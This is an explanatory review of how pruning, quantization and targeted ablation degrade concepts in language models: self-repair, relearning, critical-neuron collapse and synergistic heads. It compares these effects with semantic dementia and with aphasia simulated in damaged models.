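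When a head that compensates for a removal can't respond, other heads can compensate instead. In the 1B model, a single head supplied at least 90% of the positive response from the attention heads. When Gupta and colleagues fixed that head at its normal output, the margin still rose above its intact value. When they also fixed the copy-suppression heads, the harm rose to 0.82 logits, about the full deficit. The copy-suppression heads had not eased their suppression while the first head was free to respond, so they seem to have taken over once it was fixed.

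Some attention heads in large models still compensate for the damage. In Pythia-12B, 34 heads did so, and holding them at their normal outputs increased the damage by about 0.30 logits. The net response of all the attention heads had been only 0.07 logits, possibly because other heads changed in the opposite direction and cancelled much of the compensation.

These results make it risky to compare survival counts between models of different sizes. When Gupta and colleagues removed the top ten retrieval heads, the deficit was about 1.3 to 3.7 logits, depending on the model. Pythia-410M repaired about 80% of its deficit and Pythia-12B about 29%. If those shares held at every level of damage, it would take a deficit of 5 logits to lower the margin by 1 logit in the small model, but only 1.4 in the large one. The concept would look more than three times as robust in the small model, even if both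 models stored it in the same way.

The order in which concepts fail could also change with model size, if repair weakens for some concepts but not others. Gupta and colleagues tested only one ability, so their results can't show whether this happens. The close agreement between models in Wang and Bagci's tests suggests that differences in repair don't change the order much when the damage is random and the tasks are broad. They are more likely to affect the order when a few heads or neurons are targeted, because targeted removal is more likely to hit a primary unit and leave its backups intact.

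Researchers could partly control for repair by running each removal order twice, once normally and once with the remaining units held at the outputs they had before any removal. The held units can't adjust to the damage, so a concept that lasts much longer in the normal run depends on repair.

### Relearning a concept after pruning

A damaged model can also recover through retraining. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) tested this in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, using three small models, DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2. They first trained each model to label names in text as people, places, organisations or other things, and chose place names as the concept to remove.

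They ranked every neuron by how differently it responds, on average, to place names and to other words. They then set the weights of the top half of all neurons to zero and retrained the model on the same task. They measured performance with F1, which combines the share of the model's labels that are right with the share of names it finds, on a scale from 0 to 1. In DistilBERT, F1 across all kinds of names fell from 0.937 to 0.034 when the neurons were removed. It recovered to 0.915 after two passes through the training data and to 0.928 after eight.

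The concept of place names returned in different layers. Before pruning, DistilBERT's last layer had the largest share of the neurons that respond most to place names, 22%. After pruning and retraining, its share was 9%, and the largest share, 20%, was two layers earlier. These figures are adjusted for the number of neurons left in each layer. In GPT-2, the concept spread fairly evenly across the layers.

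In DistilBERT, the neurons that took over often seem to have responded to related words before. One had been most active on words such as "Bronze", "Egyptian" and "1970". After retraining, its top words were "Maltese", "Malaysian", "Bronze", "Egyptian" and "Nordic". Lo and colleagues suggest that such neurons were already primed for the concept, but they warn that the link is loose.

This experiment shows that a model can recover from severe damage, but it is weaker evidence about place names in particular. Removing half of all neurons lowered F1 by about 95% for place names and 96% for all names, so the damage wasn't specific to place names. In DistilGPT2, targeted pruning did less harm than random pruning. Removing the neurons ranked highest for place names lowered F1 from 0.434 to 0.385, while removing the same number at random lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219.

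It is also unclear whether the models relearned the concept from what was left of it or learned it again from scratch. The retraining data contained labelled place names, so the models could have learned the concept from those labels. The concept returned in two epochs, which is not clearly faster than learning it the first time, because the original training on the task took only three.

### Hard to remove and easy to relearn

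Memory researchers face the same problem when a person relearns a forgotten list of words. They compare the time it takes with the time the person needed at first, and call the difference savings:

savings = 1 − (time to relearn)/(time to learn).

Savings of 0 mean that the earlier learning no longer helps, and savings near 1 mean that almost everything needed for the concept was still there. The fair comparison for a language model is a second model that has lost the same number of units and never learned the concept. Without this comparison, a concept may seem to leave strong traces only because it is simple or the training data contain many examples of it.

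A concept can be easy to remove and still take much less training to relearn than it took to learn. Suppose one neuron receives a clear "place name" signal from earlier layers and passes it to the output. Removing that neuron destroys the concept at once, but the earlier layers still produce the signal, so another neuron can learn to pass it on in a few training steps. A different concept might be spread over hundreds of neurons, with no clear signal from earlier layers. It would survive many removals, but by the time it failed, most of what the model had learned about it would be gone, and relearning it could take almost as long as learning it did.

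Concepts may therefore return in quite a different order from the one in which they failed, so neither order can be inferred from the other. A researcher could test what the weights still hold by retraining the damaged model on text that leaves the concept out. If the model is retrained only to label people and organisations but also regains its ability to recognise places, the new examples can't have taught it about places directly.

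Retraining between removals makes it hard to tell the two kinds of robustness apart. A concept may last to the end of the experiment because many units carried it, or because the remaining units kept relearning it from the training data.

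## Pruning, compression and sudden collapse

Pruning and quantization reduce the computing resources needed to run a language model. Pruning sets some of the model's weights to zero, and quantization rounds the weights so that each needs fewer bits. Both damage most of the model at once without aiming at any concept, so they can show which kinds of ability a model tends to lose first. But the order of removal in pruning is biased, because engineers prune the weights that seem to matter least. This is like removing neurons from the bottom of an importance ranking.

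### Recalling facts and using the prompt

*The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (Jin, Clement and colleagues, 2023) compared the recall of facts from training with the use of information in the prompt. It tested six models from the OPT, LLaMA and Pythia families, with up to 33 billion parameters. The main pruning method, SparseGPT, zeroes a chosen share (the sparsity) of each layer's weights, then adjusts the rest so that the layer's output on a small sample of text changes as little as possible.

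The table shows the highest sparsity at which average accuracy across two OPT and two LLaMA models stayed within 5% of its original value. In the last three tasks, the prompt contains 32 labelled examples of four numbers each, and the model has to label a new example.

| Task | What the model has to do | Highest sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, question only | Recall a fact | 30% |
| WebQuestions, question only | Recall a fact | 40% |
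| TriviaQA with supporting text | Find the answer in the prompt or recall it | 50% |
| NaturalQuestions with supporting text | Find the answer in the prompt or recall it | 60% |
| DisentQA with false supporting text | Give the prompt's answer, not the true one | 70% |
| Linear classification | Learn a rule from examples | 60% |
| Two-layer network classification | Learn a rule from examples | 60% |
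| Decision-tree classification | Learn a rule from examples | 70% |

The 5% cut-off favours tasks with few possible answers. A model that falls from 80% to 76% on a two-way classification task stays within the cut-off, but it has lost 13% of its accuracy above chance. The same problem weakens Jin and colleagues' check on whether the classification tasks were too easy. They made linear classification harder until the intact models could barely learn it, and accuracy still held up under heavy pruning. But a model that starts at 55% on a two-way task has little accuracy to lose, because guessing gives about 50%.

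The questions with supporting text are better evidence, because the model has to write out the answer and can rarely guess it. Performance on these tasks also held up under more pruning than recall did. The false texts may exaggerate the difference, since a model that can no longer recall the true answer doesn't have to override it to give the one in the text. That could be why pruning improved OPT-30B's accuracy on DisentQA by 9.7%, although Jin and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

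Gema and colleagues found the opposite order when they removed attention heads, with retrieval from the prompt failing while facts survived. Both results make sense if retrieval depends on a few strong weights. Pruning spares those weights, but removing the heads most involved in retrieval takes them out first. Sager and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in small networks when they changed the direction of removal.

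### Newer models

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) pruned a newer model, Qwen3-8B-Base, which lost its ability to do maths before its recall of facts. Its score on the GSM8K word problems fell from 87.6% to 28.1% at 70% sparsity and was close to zero at higher sparsities, while its recall of facts declined more gradually.

This doesn't contradict Jin and colleagues' findings, because solving a problem in several steps is a different ability from copying an answer or learning a simple rule. A long answer also has more steps that can go wrong. If a solution takes eight steps and all of them must be right, a drop in the reliability of each step from 98% to 85% is enough to produce a fall of this size. In one example at 70% sparsity, the pruned model still wrote well-formed arithmetic but left out a step.

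Some pruned models fail because they never finish. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) found that pruning made models that write out long chains of reasoning more likely to start repeating themselves. In two of these models at 70% sparsity, the chance of going from making progress to looping was about 0.1 on a set of maths problems, several times the rate in the intact models. If that chance applied at each of 20 steps, only 12% of solutions would avoid a loop, however well the model could do the maths.

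At a given sparsity, the pruning method can determine how much factual knowledge a model keeps. In *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026), Qwen3-8B at about 43% sparsity answered 25.2% of a set of factual questions correctly when an AI agent had guided the pruning, but 1.3% when the method zeroed weights in a fixed pattern. The agent-guided pruning also did less general damage, raising perplexity by 96% rather than 524%, so sparsity alone is a poor measure of how much a model has been damaged. Quantization is similarly hard to measure by a single number. Across 76 quantized versions of models from five families, *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the damage depended on the model's size, the method and the type of task as well as the number of bits.

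*Fragile Knowledge, Robust Instruction-Following* (2025) removed whole feed-forward neurons from two small Llama models. The 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU fell from 56% to 26%, about the same as guessing, while its instruction-following score rose from 9% to 13%. This is weak evidence that instruction-following is robust, because the intact model had little of that ability to lose.

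### Rare words and rare features

Compression often causes disproportionate losses on rare examples and in languages with less training data, according to earlier studies cited by Gupta and colleagues.

In *The Rediscovery Hypothesis*, Nikoulina, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2021) show how hard it is to trace such losses to what the model has stored. They pruned several older models and trained probes to identify each word's part of speech. The rarer a word was in the model's training data, the more the probe's accuracy on it fell. But words that are rare in one collection of text are usually rare in others, so the probe had also seen few examples of them.

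The researchers therefore separated words that were rare in the probe's training data from words that were rare in the model's. Accuracy stayed almost constant up to 40% pruning for words that were common in the probe's data, even if they were rare in the model's. It fell more for words that were rare in the probe's data, even those the model had seen often. Words that were rare in both datasets did not lose more accuracy than words rare only in the probe's data until pruning reached 70%. Most of the apparent loss of rare words at moderate pruning was therefore due to a weakness of the probe. Nikoulina and colleagues also retrained the models after pruning, so the experiment is better evidence of what a smaller network can learn than of what a trained network forgets.

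Individual features can degrade before any behavioural test reveals a problem. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) rounded the weights of Gemma-2-2B to between 8 and 4 bits and read the model's activations with the same sparse autoencoder each time. For each feature, Duan calculated the correlation between its activations in the original and rounded models on the same 500,000 tokens. A feature "survived" if the correlation was above 0.9, was "degraded" if it was between 0.5 and 0.9, and was "damaged" if it was below 0.5.

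| Bits per weight | Survived | Degraded | Damaged | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 81.3% | 18.7% | 0% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 51.3% | 48.7% | 0% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 27.7% | 66.4% | 5.9% | +17.7% |
| 4 | 12.4% | 32.9% | 54.7% | +46.1% |

At 7 bits, 18.7% of the features had degraded, although perplexity improved. The improvement is weak evidence that the model's abilities were intact, because the original model's perplexity was 459, or 46 when Duan gave it more context. Both figures are far too high for a working model of this size.

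Features with strong peak activations lasted longest. At 6 bits, 92% of features in the top quarter by peak activation survived, compared with 5% in the bottom quarter. Duan also pruned the model until its perplexity roughly matched the 6-bit version's. Pruning damaged the features in almost the same order as rounding, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

Rare features, those active on few tokens, were not more fragile. Once Duan controlled for strength, they survived better than common ones. The correlation measure may account for some of this. Suppose a feature is active on a share p of tokens, always at strength a, and rounding adds random noise of variance σ² wherever it is active. The correlation is then

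r = 1/√(1 + σ²/(a²(1 − p))).

If σ²/a² is 0.15, a feature active on 0.1% of tokens has a correlation of 0.93 and survives. A feature active on half of all tokens has a correlation of 0.88 and counts as degraded, even though its noise is the same relative to its strength.

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, report a much larger advantage for rare features. They trained separate autoencoders on the intact and pruned models and counted a feature as surviving if it had a close match in the other autoencoder. After they pruned 30% of Gemma 3 1B's weights, 76% of the rarest fifth of features survived, compared with 15% of the most common fifth.

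This result may be an artefact of how the autoencoders are initialised. Two autoencoders trained on the same model from different random starting points matched on fewer than 4% of their features, so the high survival rates probably depend on a shared starting point. A feature that is rarely active gets few updates in training, so it may stay near its starting point and could match a feature in the other autoencoder however pruning had changed the model. Comparing autoencoders with different starting points would test this. Borobia and colleagues also found that features without a match affected the model's output as much as those with one, so a missing match doesn't show that pruning removed something important to the output.

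### Rarity, difficulty or storage?

Jin and colleagues suggest that facts fail early because they need so much storage. Each independent fact takes up some weights, so a smaller model can store fewer facts. By contrast, a single compact mechanism might learn many kinds of rule from a prompt.

The evidence for this includes unpruned models. Replacing OPT-30B with OPT-13B, which Meta had trained separately on the same amount of text, lowered recall accuracy by more than 5%. With supporting text in the prompt, accuracy fell by no more than 5% even with a 6.7-billion-parameter model. Using smaller models trained from scratch avoids a possible bias in SparseGPT, which could itself favour the use of the prompt. SparseGPT protects whatever matters for processing its small sample of text, so it would keep a mechanism that the model uses all the time but could lose a fact that the sample never mentions.

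Jin and colleagues also found that pruning 60% of the feed-forward weights in LLaMA-13B lowered recall accuracy by 14% more than pruning 60% of the attention weights, while the two did similar damage to linear classification. This fits the idea that feed-forward layers store facts, but those layers also contain about twice as many weights, so pruning the same percentage removed more of the model.

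Difficulty could still explain part of the pattern. An answer that appears in the prompt probably starts with a wider margin over other answers than one the model has to recall, and wide margins helped tasks last longer in Wang and Bagci's tests. A rare fact may have both a narrow margin and few weights devoted to it, because the model had few chances to learn it in training. A researcher could separate these explanations by comparing rare and common facts that start with the same margin. If the rare ones still failed first, the margin couldn't be the reason. For individual features, Duan's results suggest that signal strength matters more than rarity.

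### A handful of neurons that can disable a model

Severe damage can leave a model unable to produce any sensible answer, and it then no longer loses some concepts before others. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (2026) found both partial loss and collapse in Llama-3.1-8B. When the 4-bit version got a fact wrong, the right answer still gained some probability in the middle and late layers before other answers overtook it. In the 2-bit version, the right answer's probability stayed near zero in every layer, and tens of thousands of tokens ranked above it.

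Removing a few well-chosen neurons can have an equally drastic effect. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched for such "critical neurons" in 21 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters:

1. Run the model on a 30-token passage from Wikipedia and record each neuron's activation.
2. Add random noise to the vectors that represent the passage, 100 times, and average how far each activation moves.
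3. Rank the neurons from most to least sensitive.
4. Zero them from the top, one more at a time, until perplexity on the passage has risen tenfold.

Six of the models needed only three neurons, while Qwen2.5-32B needed 45. Most of the critical neurons were in the outputs of feed-forward layers near the beginning or end of the network. A "neuron" there is one entry of the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream. In Gemma-7B, removing three raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 10 to about 6 × 10²¹, far worse than giving every token the same probability. (The paper's abstract attributes a rise of this size to a 72B model, whose perplexity actually rose from 10 to about 22,000.)

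Qin and colleagues illustrate the collapse by asking a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model for the capital of France. The probability of "Paris" was 0.738 with one neuron removed, 0.457 with two and 0.000005 with three. "Paris" was still the most likely answer after two removals, but 30,697 tokens ranked above it after the third.

After Llama-3.3-70B lost its seven critical neurons, it produced only backslashes whether it was asked about France, Shakespeare, Brazil or the sum 2 + 2, so these neurons have no special connection to Paris. It and two other models of similar size also scored zero on all seven benchmarks, which ranged from computer code to factual questions. An experimenter who tested only capital cities would see the same drop and could easily conclude that these neurons store the model's knowledge of capitals.

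Qin and colleagues then removed every combination of the four critical neurons in each of two small Llama models.

| Neurons removed | Perplexity, Llama-3.2-1B | Perplexity, Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.1 to 18.5 | 13.4 to 13.7 |
| Any two | 19.0 to 19.7 | 13.9 to 14.2 |
| Any three | 22.7 to 24.9 | 15.4 to 30.2 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

Measuring every combination of neurons makes it possible to calculate their interactions exactly. Removing all four neurons from the 1B model raises the logarithm of perplexity by 11.39. Of this rise, 10.63 (93%) comes from the four-way interaction, which is what remains after subtracting the effects of single neurons, pairs and triples.

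Any one of the four neurons can largely keep the model working, so they are better described as redundant. Qin and colleagues instead describe them as a tightly coupled circuit in which each depends on the others, but then removing one should have been enough to break the circuit. Redundancy also explains why the collapse is so sudden, because the damage stays small until the last of the four is removed.

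The function of these neurons is less clear. Qin and colleagues argue that they aren't just numerical outliers, because the results were almost the same at three levels of numerical precision. That rules out rounding errors, but not the possibility that the neurons normally have very large, nearly constant activations that later layers rely on. Replacing the activations with their averages instead of zeros would help test this.

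### Reading the order before the collapse

When a model collapses, all the concepts that were still intact get the same survival count, however robustly the model stored each one. Those counts are censored, so an experimenter can infer the order of loss only from the earlier failures.

An alternative is to find the critical neurons in advance and leave them intact. This is practical because, according to Qin and colleagues, a given model has the same critical neurons whatever the language or type of text, provided the passage is longer than ten tokens. The neurons also stayed the same after fine-tuning. Deng and colleagues took a similar precaution by leaving out very common features.

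Random removal is less likely to cause this kind of collapse early, because it must remove every critical neuron. If there are four, removing a random half of all neurons removes all four about 6% of the time, and removing 80% does so about 41% of the time. Removing neurons in ranked order could cause a collapse almost at once if the ranking happens to place all four near the top.

*Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* repeated the search in two models that describe images. LLaVA-1.5-7b collapsed after losing four neurons in the outputs of its feed-forward layers, two near the beginning of its language model and two near the end. The same four neurons caused the collapse for all ten kinds of object in the pictures. InstructBLIP, a model of similar size, collapsed only after losing at least 1,000 neurons, so not all models are this fragile.

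The number of neurons removed before InstructBLIP collapsed varied from 1,000 for pictures of cars and tables to 14,400 for pictures of trains. The researchers counted a collapse only when perplexity rose at least tenfold in a single step of 100 neurons, so a model that got worse gradually could have been useless long before it counted as collapsed. The numbers therefore may not show the order in which the model loses concepts, or that "train" is the most robust.

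Perplexity was also a poor indicator of when the decline began. In both models, the descriptions first became a poor match for the pictures and began to contain meaningless tokens, while perplexity changed modestly at most. It rose sharply only later. An experimenter who uses perplexity to decide when to stop could therefore count concepts as lost when the model had only begun to lose its ability to write. When the damage was instead to the parts that process images, the descriptions stopped matching the pictures, but perplexity stayed fairly stable.

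### Heads that work in combination

The critical neurons are redundant with one another. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues looked for the opposite case, attention heads that carry information only in combination. Their method divides what two sources X₁ and X₂ reveal about a target Y into four parts:

I(Y; X₁, X₂) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic.

If X₁ and X₂ are separate coin flips and Y records whether they match, neither flip alone gives any information about Y, but together they determine it, so all the information is synergistic. If X₁, X₂ and Y are always identical, all the information is redundant.

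To apply this to a language model, the researchers recorded the strength of each head's output while the model wrote 100-token responses. For every pair of heads, they measured how much redundant and synergistic information the heads' strengths at one token carried about their strengths at the next. They averaged these figures for each head over all its pairs, ranked the heads by synergy and by redundancy, and subtracted one rank from the other. The most synergistic heads were in the middle layers, and the most redundant ones were in the early and late layers. In Pythia-1B, this pattern was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually.

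They then removed heads cumulatively (or experts, in DeepSeek V2 Lite), starting with the most synergistic. In all four models, this changed the output more than removing them in any of five random orders. In a separate test, they added noise to a quarter of the heads at a time and gave the models competition maths problems. Accuracy fell most when the noise was in the most synergistic heads and least when it was in the most redundant ones.

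An ability that depends on combining information from several heads should be fragile under random damage. Suppose one ability needs all of four heads, and another needs any one of four. Removing a quarter of all heads at random leaves the first ability intact about 32% of the time and the second about 99.6% of the time. This could help explain why multi-step maths often fails early.

The experiments only partly support that explanation. The ranking measures synergy in the heads' activity, but it doesn't test for synergy under ablation, where removing two heads would do less damage than the sum of their separate effects. The synergistic heads are also concentrated in the middle layers, so removing them may do more harm because of where they are. A control that removed random heads from the same layers would separate the effect of synergy from the effect of position. The maths test also lacks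 a comparison with a task that requires little combining of information, such as recalling a single fact, so it can't show that synergistic heads matter more for maths than for other tasks.

The removal experiment can't show which abilities were lost, because it measured damage only by KL divergence. If p is the intact model's probability for each possible next token and q is the damaged model's, this is

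KL = Σ p ln(p/q),

averaged over the tokens of the intact model's response. Suppose the intact model gives one word a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, and the damaged model reverses them. The divergence at that token is 0.8 × ln 9, or about 1.76. It is the same whether the words are "large" and "big", which hardly changes the meaning, or "Paris" and "Rome", which turns a correct answer into a wrong one.

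The average can also hide a lost fact. If the swap from "Paris" to "Rome" is the only change in a 100-token response, the average divergence is 0.018. Slight changes in wording at every token can produce the same average without losing any facts.

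## Comparison with brain damage and simulated aphasia

The idea that the order in which concepts are lost reveals a hierarchy among them comes from neurology, particularly the study of semantic dementia. Researchers have also damaged language models to imitate aphasia, a loss of language that often follows a stroke.

### The order of loss in patients

Warrington (1975), in *The Selective Impairment of Semantic Memory*, described three patients who had trouble recognising common objects. Their knowledge of narrow categories was more vulnerable than their knowledge of broad ones, so a patient might know that a picture showed an animal but not which animal. Warrington explained this with a theory from the early days of computer simulation, in which memory is a tree of categories with the broadest at the top. In this account, the disease destroys the narrowest categories first, reversing the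 order in which children learn them.

Hodges, Graham and Patterson (1995), in *Charting the progression in semantic dementia*, followed one patient, JL, for two years. At first JL could list animals about as well as a healthy person at the low end of the normal range, but could name hardly any musical instruments or dog breeds. JL could still sort pictures into living things and manmade objects long after sorting animals by size or ferocity had become difficult.

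JL also named 260 drawings on four occasions. The answers for a few of the birds show how the errors changed:

| Drawing | September 1991 | March 1992 | March 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | chicken | chicken | animal |
| Swan | swan | bird | animal |
| Eagle | duck | bird | horse |
| Peacock | duck | bird | vehicle |

JL first confused birds with similar birds, then called most of them "bird", and finally called them "animal" or gave the name of something very different. Across all the drawings, JL gave the names of close relatives less often, and broad labels and names from other categories more often. In the first session, JL never confused a living thing with a manmade one. By the fourth, almost half of the errors between categories confused the two, so even the broadest distinction had begun to fail. The stages overlap, since "animal" and "vehicle" come from the same session.

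Word frequency could explain part of this order. At one stage JL called every land animal "cat", "dog" or "horse", which are both typical animals and common words. *Primary Progressive Aphasia Treatment* (2025) describes patients who find specific, rare words harder than generic, common ones throughout the disease. Damaged language models also drift towards common answers. Frequency can't be the whole explanation for JL, because the broad distinction also lasted longer in picture sorting, which doesn't require producing a word. But judging an animal's ferocity may be harder than judging whether something is alive.

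Clinicians also distinguish losing knowledge from losing access to it. After a stroke, a patient may call a dog a "doll" on one trial and name it correctly on another, which suggests that the knowledge is intact. *Naming and Knowing Revisited* contrasts this with the naming failures in progressive semantic loss. Asking a damaged language model for the same fact in several wordings is likewise a way to tell lost knowledge from lost access.

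### Why a network might lose fine distinctions first

Patients lose specific facts before general ones, the opposite of what should happen if knowledge were stored in a tree of categories and damage broke its links at random. Retrieving the fact that a canary is alive would require following links from "canary" to "bird", "animal" and "living thing", and breaking any of these links would lose the fact. The fact that a canary is yellow would need only one link, so it should survive longer.

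Rogers and McClelland (2008), in *Précis of Semantic Cognition*, summarise a theory that does not use the tree. Their network receives an item and a relation, such as "canary" and "can", and learns to produce "grow", "move", "fly" and "sing". It represents each item as a pattern across a few hidden units. To simulate dementia, they added increasing amounts of random noise to these patterns. The network lost "sing" before "move" and "grow" because the canary's pattern, even with noise, still resembles those of other animals, as in the similarity explanation. It also began to produce leaves as a property of pine trees, much as one patient, drawing from memory, gave a swan four legs.

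The network had so few hidden units that a single instance of damage had erratic effects, so Rogers and McClelland averaged the effects of many. The result also depends on the properties the network learned, which the researchers had largely written by hand. *Extending the Rogers and McClelland Model of Semantic Cognition* tries to overcome this limitation by starting from images.

The linear networks that Saxe and colleagues studied make the effects of learning and damage easier to calculate. Consider eight items: a canary, robin, salmon, sunfish, oak, pine, rose and daisy. All eight share one property, and each group in the hierarchy (animals, plants, birds, fish, trees and flowers) has one property of its own. Each item also has one unique property. The data then contain eight patterns of different strengths, measured by their singular values:

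| Pattern | Number of patterns | Strength of each |
|---|---|---|
| What all eight items share | 1 | √15 ≈ 3.87 |
| Animals or plants | 1 | √7 ≈ 2.65 |
| Birds or fish, trees or flowers | 2 | √3 ≈ 1.73 |
| Canary or robin, and the three other pairs | 4 | 1 |

Broad distinctions are stronger because they explain more of the data. Knowing that something is an animal helps predict the properties of animals in general, of birds and fish, and of individual animals, while telling a canary from a robin helps predict only the properties unique to each.

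In a network with a hidden layer, the time needed to learn a distinction of strength s is roughly

t = (τ/s) ln(s/ε),

where τ sets the speed of learning and ε is the small strength from which learning starts. Apart from the logarithm, telling a canary from a robin takes about 2.6 times as long as telling animals from plants. Without a hidden layer this order disappears. By time t, such a network has learned the same share of every distinction, 1 − e^(−t/τ).

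It is tempting to assume that damage simply reverses the order of learning, but deleting hidden neurons doesn't do this by itself. Suppose hidden neuron i carries a share qᵢ of a distinction of strength s, and the shares add up to 1. After some neurons are gone, the remaining strength is

s × (sum of qᵢ over the remaining neurons).

Deleting a random half of the neurons therefore halves every distinction on average, broad or fine. Saxe and colleagues show that training doesn't determine how the distinctions are divided among the hidden neurons, so there is no reason to expect the broad ones to be better protected from deletion.

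With a fixed threshold, as in the earlier four-item example, broad distinctions last longer than fine ones. All the distinctions shrink in the same proportion, but the fine ones start closer to the threshold.

### Damage with continued learning

Jarvis, Klar and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Role of Relearning in Semantic Dementia*, tested whether damage alone could reproduce the disease. They trained networks on hierarchical data, then deleted all the hidden neurons in steps. After each deletion, they retrained some networks for 200 passes through the data and gave the others no further training. No network had a threshold on its output. The table shows each error as a percentage of an untrained network's error. ReLU neurons, a common non-linear kind, output zero when their input is negative.

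| Hidden neurons | Retraining | Error at the broadest level | Error at the finest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | None | 58.25% | 79.88% |
| Linear | 200 passes | 0% | 62.50% |
| ReLU | None | 51.50% | 84.50% |
| ReLU | 200 passes | 2.75% | 62.50% |

Jarvis and colleagues conclude that a damaged network loses all levels at once without retraining, unlike patients, but loses fine detail first when it is retrained. Even without retraining, however, the error was larger at the finest level, so damage alone weakly reproduced the order seen in patients, and retraining made that order much clearer. One likely reason for the larger error is that deleting neurons makes the distinctions interfere with each other, which does proportionally more harm to weak ones.

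The eight-item example shows why. A linear network with k hidden neurons can hold at most k patterns, and with enough training it keeps the strongest k. With four neurons left, the network still separates birds, fish, trees and flowers perfectly, but treats the canary and the robin as the same average bird. With two left, it can only tell animals from plants. With three left, it misses five eighths (62.5%) of the variation in the items' unique properties, which matches the table.

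Retraining repaired the broad distinctions almost completely and the fine ones only partly. It did not make the networks lose fine details sooner, since they made fewer errors at the finest level with retraining than without it. Jarvis and colleagues also retrained a network on data in which some items appeared twice as often as others. The network began to give the rarer items the properties of the common ones, much as JL called every land animal a cat, dog or horse.

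This theory about patients has been tested only in simulations. Jarvis and colleagues acknowledge that there is good evidence for relearning after sudden injuries such as strokes, but much less in chronic diseases. Specific properties can also be lost first without relearning, as happened in Rogers and McClelland's network, which has non-linear output units.

Most ablation experiments on language models use a frozen model, whose weights aren't updated after each removal, so they correspond to the networks without retraining. If a frozen model clearly loses "dog" before "animal", relearning can't be the reason. The cause might be similarity, a real dependence, a larger number of copies, or the way the model chooses its answer. Choosing the token with the highest logit works somewhat like a threshold, because a weakened concept's token can still be chosen until another token has a higher logit.

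The opposite result, in which a language model loses "dog" and "animal" at the same time, would be just as hard to interpret. The model may still have organised the two concepts as a hierarchy, because the linear networks had learned the hierarchy perfectly and still lost much of every level together without retraining.

Retraining the model between removals would imitate the proposed disease process more closely, but the order in which it lost concepts would then be weaker evidence of how the original model stored them.

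To compare a damaged model with JL more directly, researchers could sort its wrong answers into close relatives of the right answer, broader labels and members of other categories. For example, when Deng and colleagues removed the features for China, Gemma 2 named Madrid as the capital, which is a close relative. Counting each kind of error at each level of random damage would show whether broader labels and members of other categories become more common as the damage increases, as they did over time in JL.

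### Damaging and retraining experts

Studies that compare damaged language models with patients have mostly looked at aphasia. In Broca's aphasia, speech is halting and ungrammatical, but comprehension is relatively good. In Wernicke's aphasia, speech is fluent but makes little sense. People with semantic dementia usually keep their grammar until late in the disease. Simulated aphasia therefore tests whether grammar and meaning can fail separately, but not whether specific concepts fail before general ones.

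Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Brains and Models*, damaged OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 1,024 experts. They overwrote one expert's weights with random values, tested the model, and restored the expert before damaging the next. They tested meaning by measuring how well the model's ratings of sentence similarity correlated with people's. They tested grammar by measuring how often the model preferred the correct sentence in a pair, where guessing gives 50%.

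Damaging a single expert lowered the meaning score in 551 cases and the grammar score in 1,020, so nearly every expert contributed something to grammar. The researchers set aside four experts that mattered greatly to both tests, then damaged the others cumulatively, starting with those whose damage had done the most harm. Damaging the top 10% of the meaning experts cut the correlation on the meaning test from 0.569 to 0.107, and further damage left it near 0.1. Damaging the top 10% of the grammar experts cut accuracy on the grammar test from 75.4% to 57.4%, and accuracy fell to about 49%, the level of guessing, once more than 30% were damaged.

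At 20% damage to the meaning experts, the model described making a sandwich as "the process of a process". At 10% damage to the grammar experts, it kept repeating "classic". Wang and colleagues compare these answers to those of patients with Wernicke's and Broca's aphasia. Beyond these levels, the models began to produce incoherent text.

The model became incoherent after losing about 110 of the 551 meaning experts (20%) or 102 of the 1,020 grammar experts (10%). Grammar looks more fragile in percentages because its list is longer, but the number of experts lost was roughly the same. That similarity would also be expected from a general collapse, which a comparison with random experts could test, but the study reports none. It also doesn't report how the model with damaged meaning experts did on grammar, or the reverse, so the scores can't show that the two abilities failed separately.

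Wang and colleagues then froze the damaged experts and retrained the others on everyday conversations. Grammar accuracy rose from 57.4% to 65.4%, recovering 44% of the loss. The correlation for meaning rose from 0.089 to 0.210, recovering 25% of the loss. When they instead trained on examples from the tests' own datasets, the models scored 98.9% on grammar and 0.619 on meaning, better than the intact model on both. Recovery alone can't explain scores above the original level, so the models must also have learned to do the tests better. Giving the intact model the same training would separate the two effects.

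### Scoring damage on a clinical test

In a later study, *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), several of the same researchers added a random control and a clinical score. They tested OLMoE and OLMo, a related model without experts. They trained copies of each model on transcripts of patients with Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia and recorded which units contributed most to learning the transcripts. The units were whole experts in OLMoE and feed-forward neurons in OLMo. The researchers then damaged the top 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% and 2% of these units in the original models.

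The study used a text-only version of the Western Aphasia Battery, which combines spontaneous speech, comprehension, repetition and naming into a score from 0 to 100. Clinicians count a score below 93.8 as aphasia. The size of the drop is more informative than the diagnosis, because the intact models scored between 93.97 and 94.82 and almost any damage would have pushed them below the cutoff.

Scores fell steadily as the damage increased, and damaging the selected units lowered them more than damaging the same number of random ones. The gap was widest at high levels of damage. OLMoE with random damage to 2% of its experts answered "How are you today?" by saying that it was doing well. With the same amount of damage to the experts linked to Broca's aphasia, it answered only "Yes". OLMo with damage to its Wernicke units replied, "You are not an AI model."

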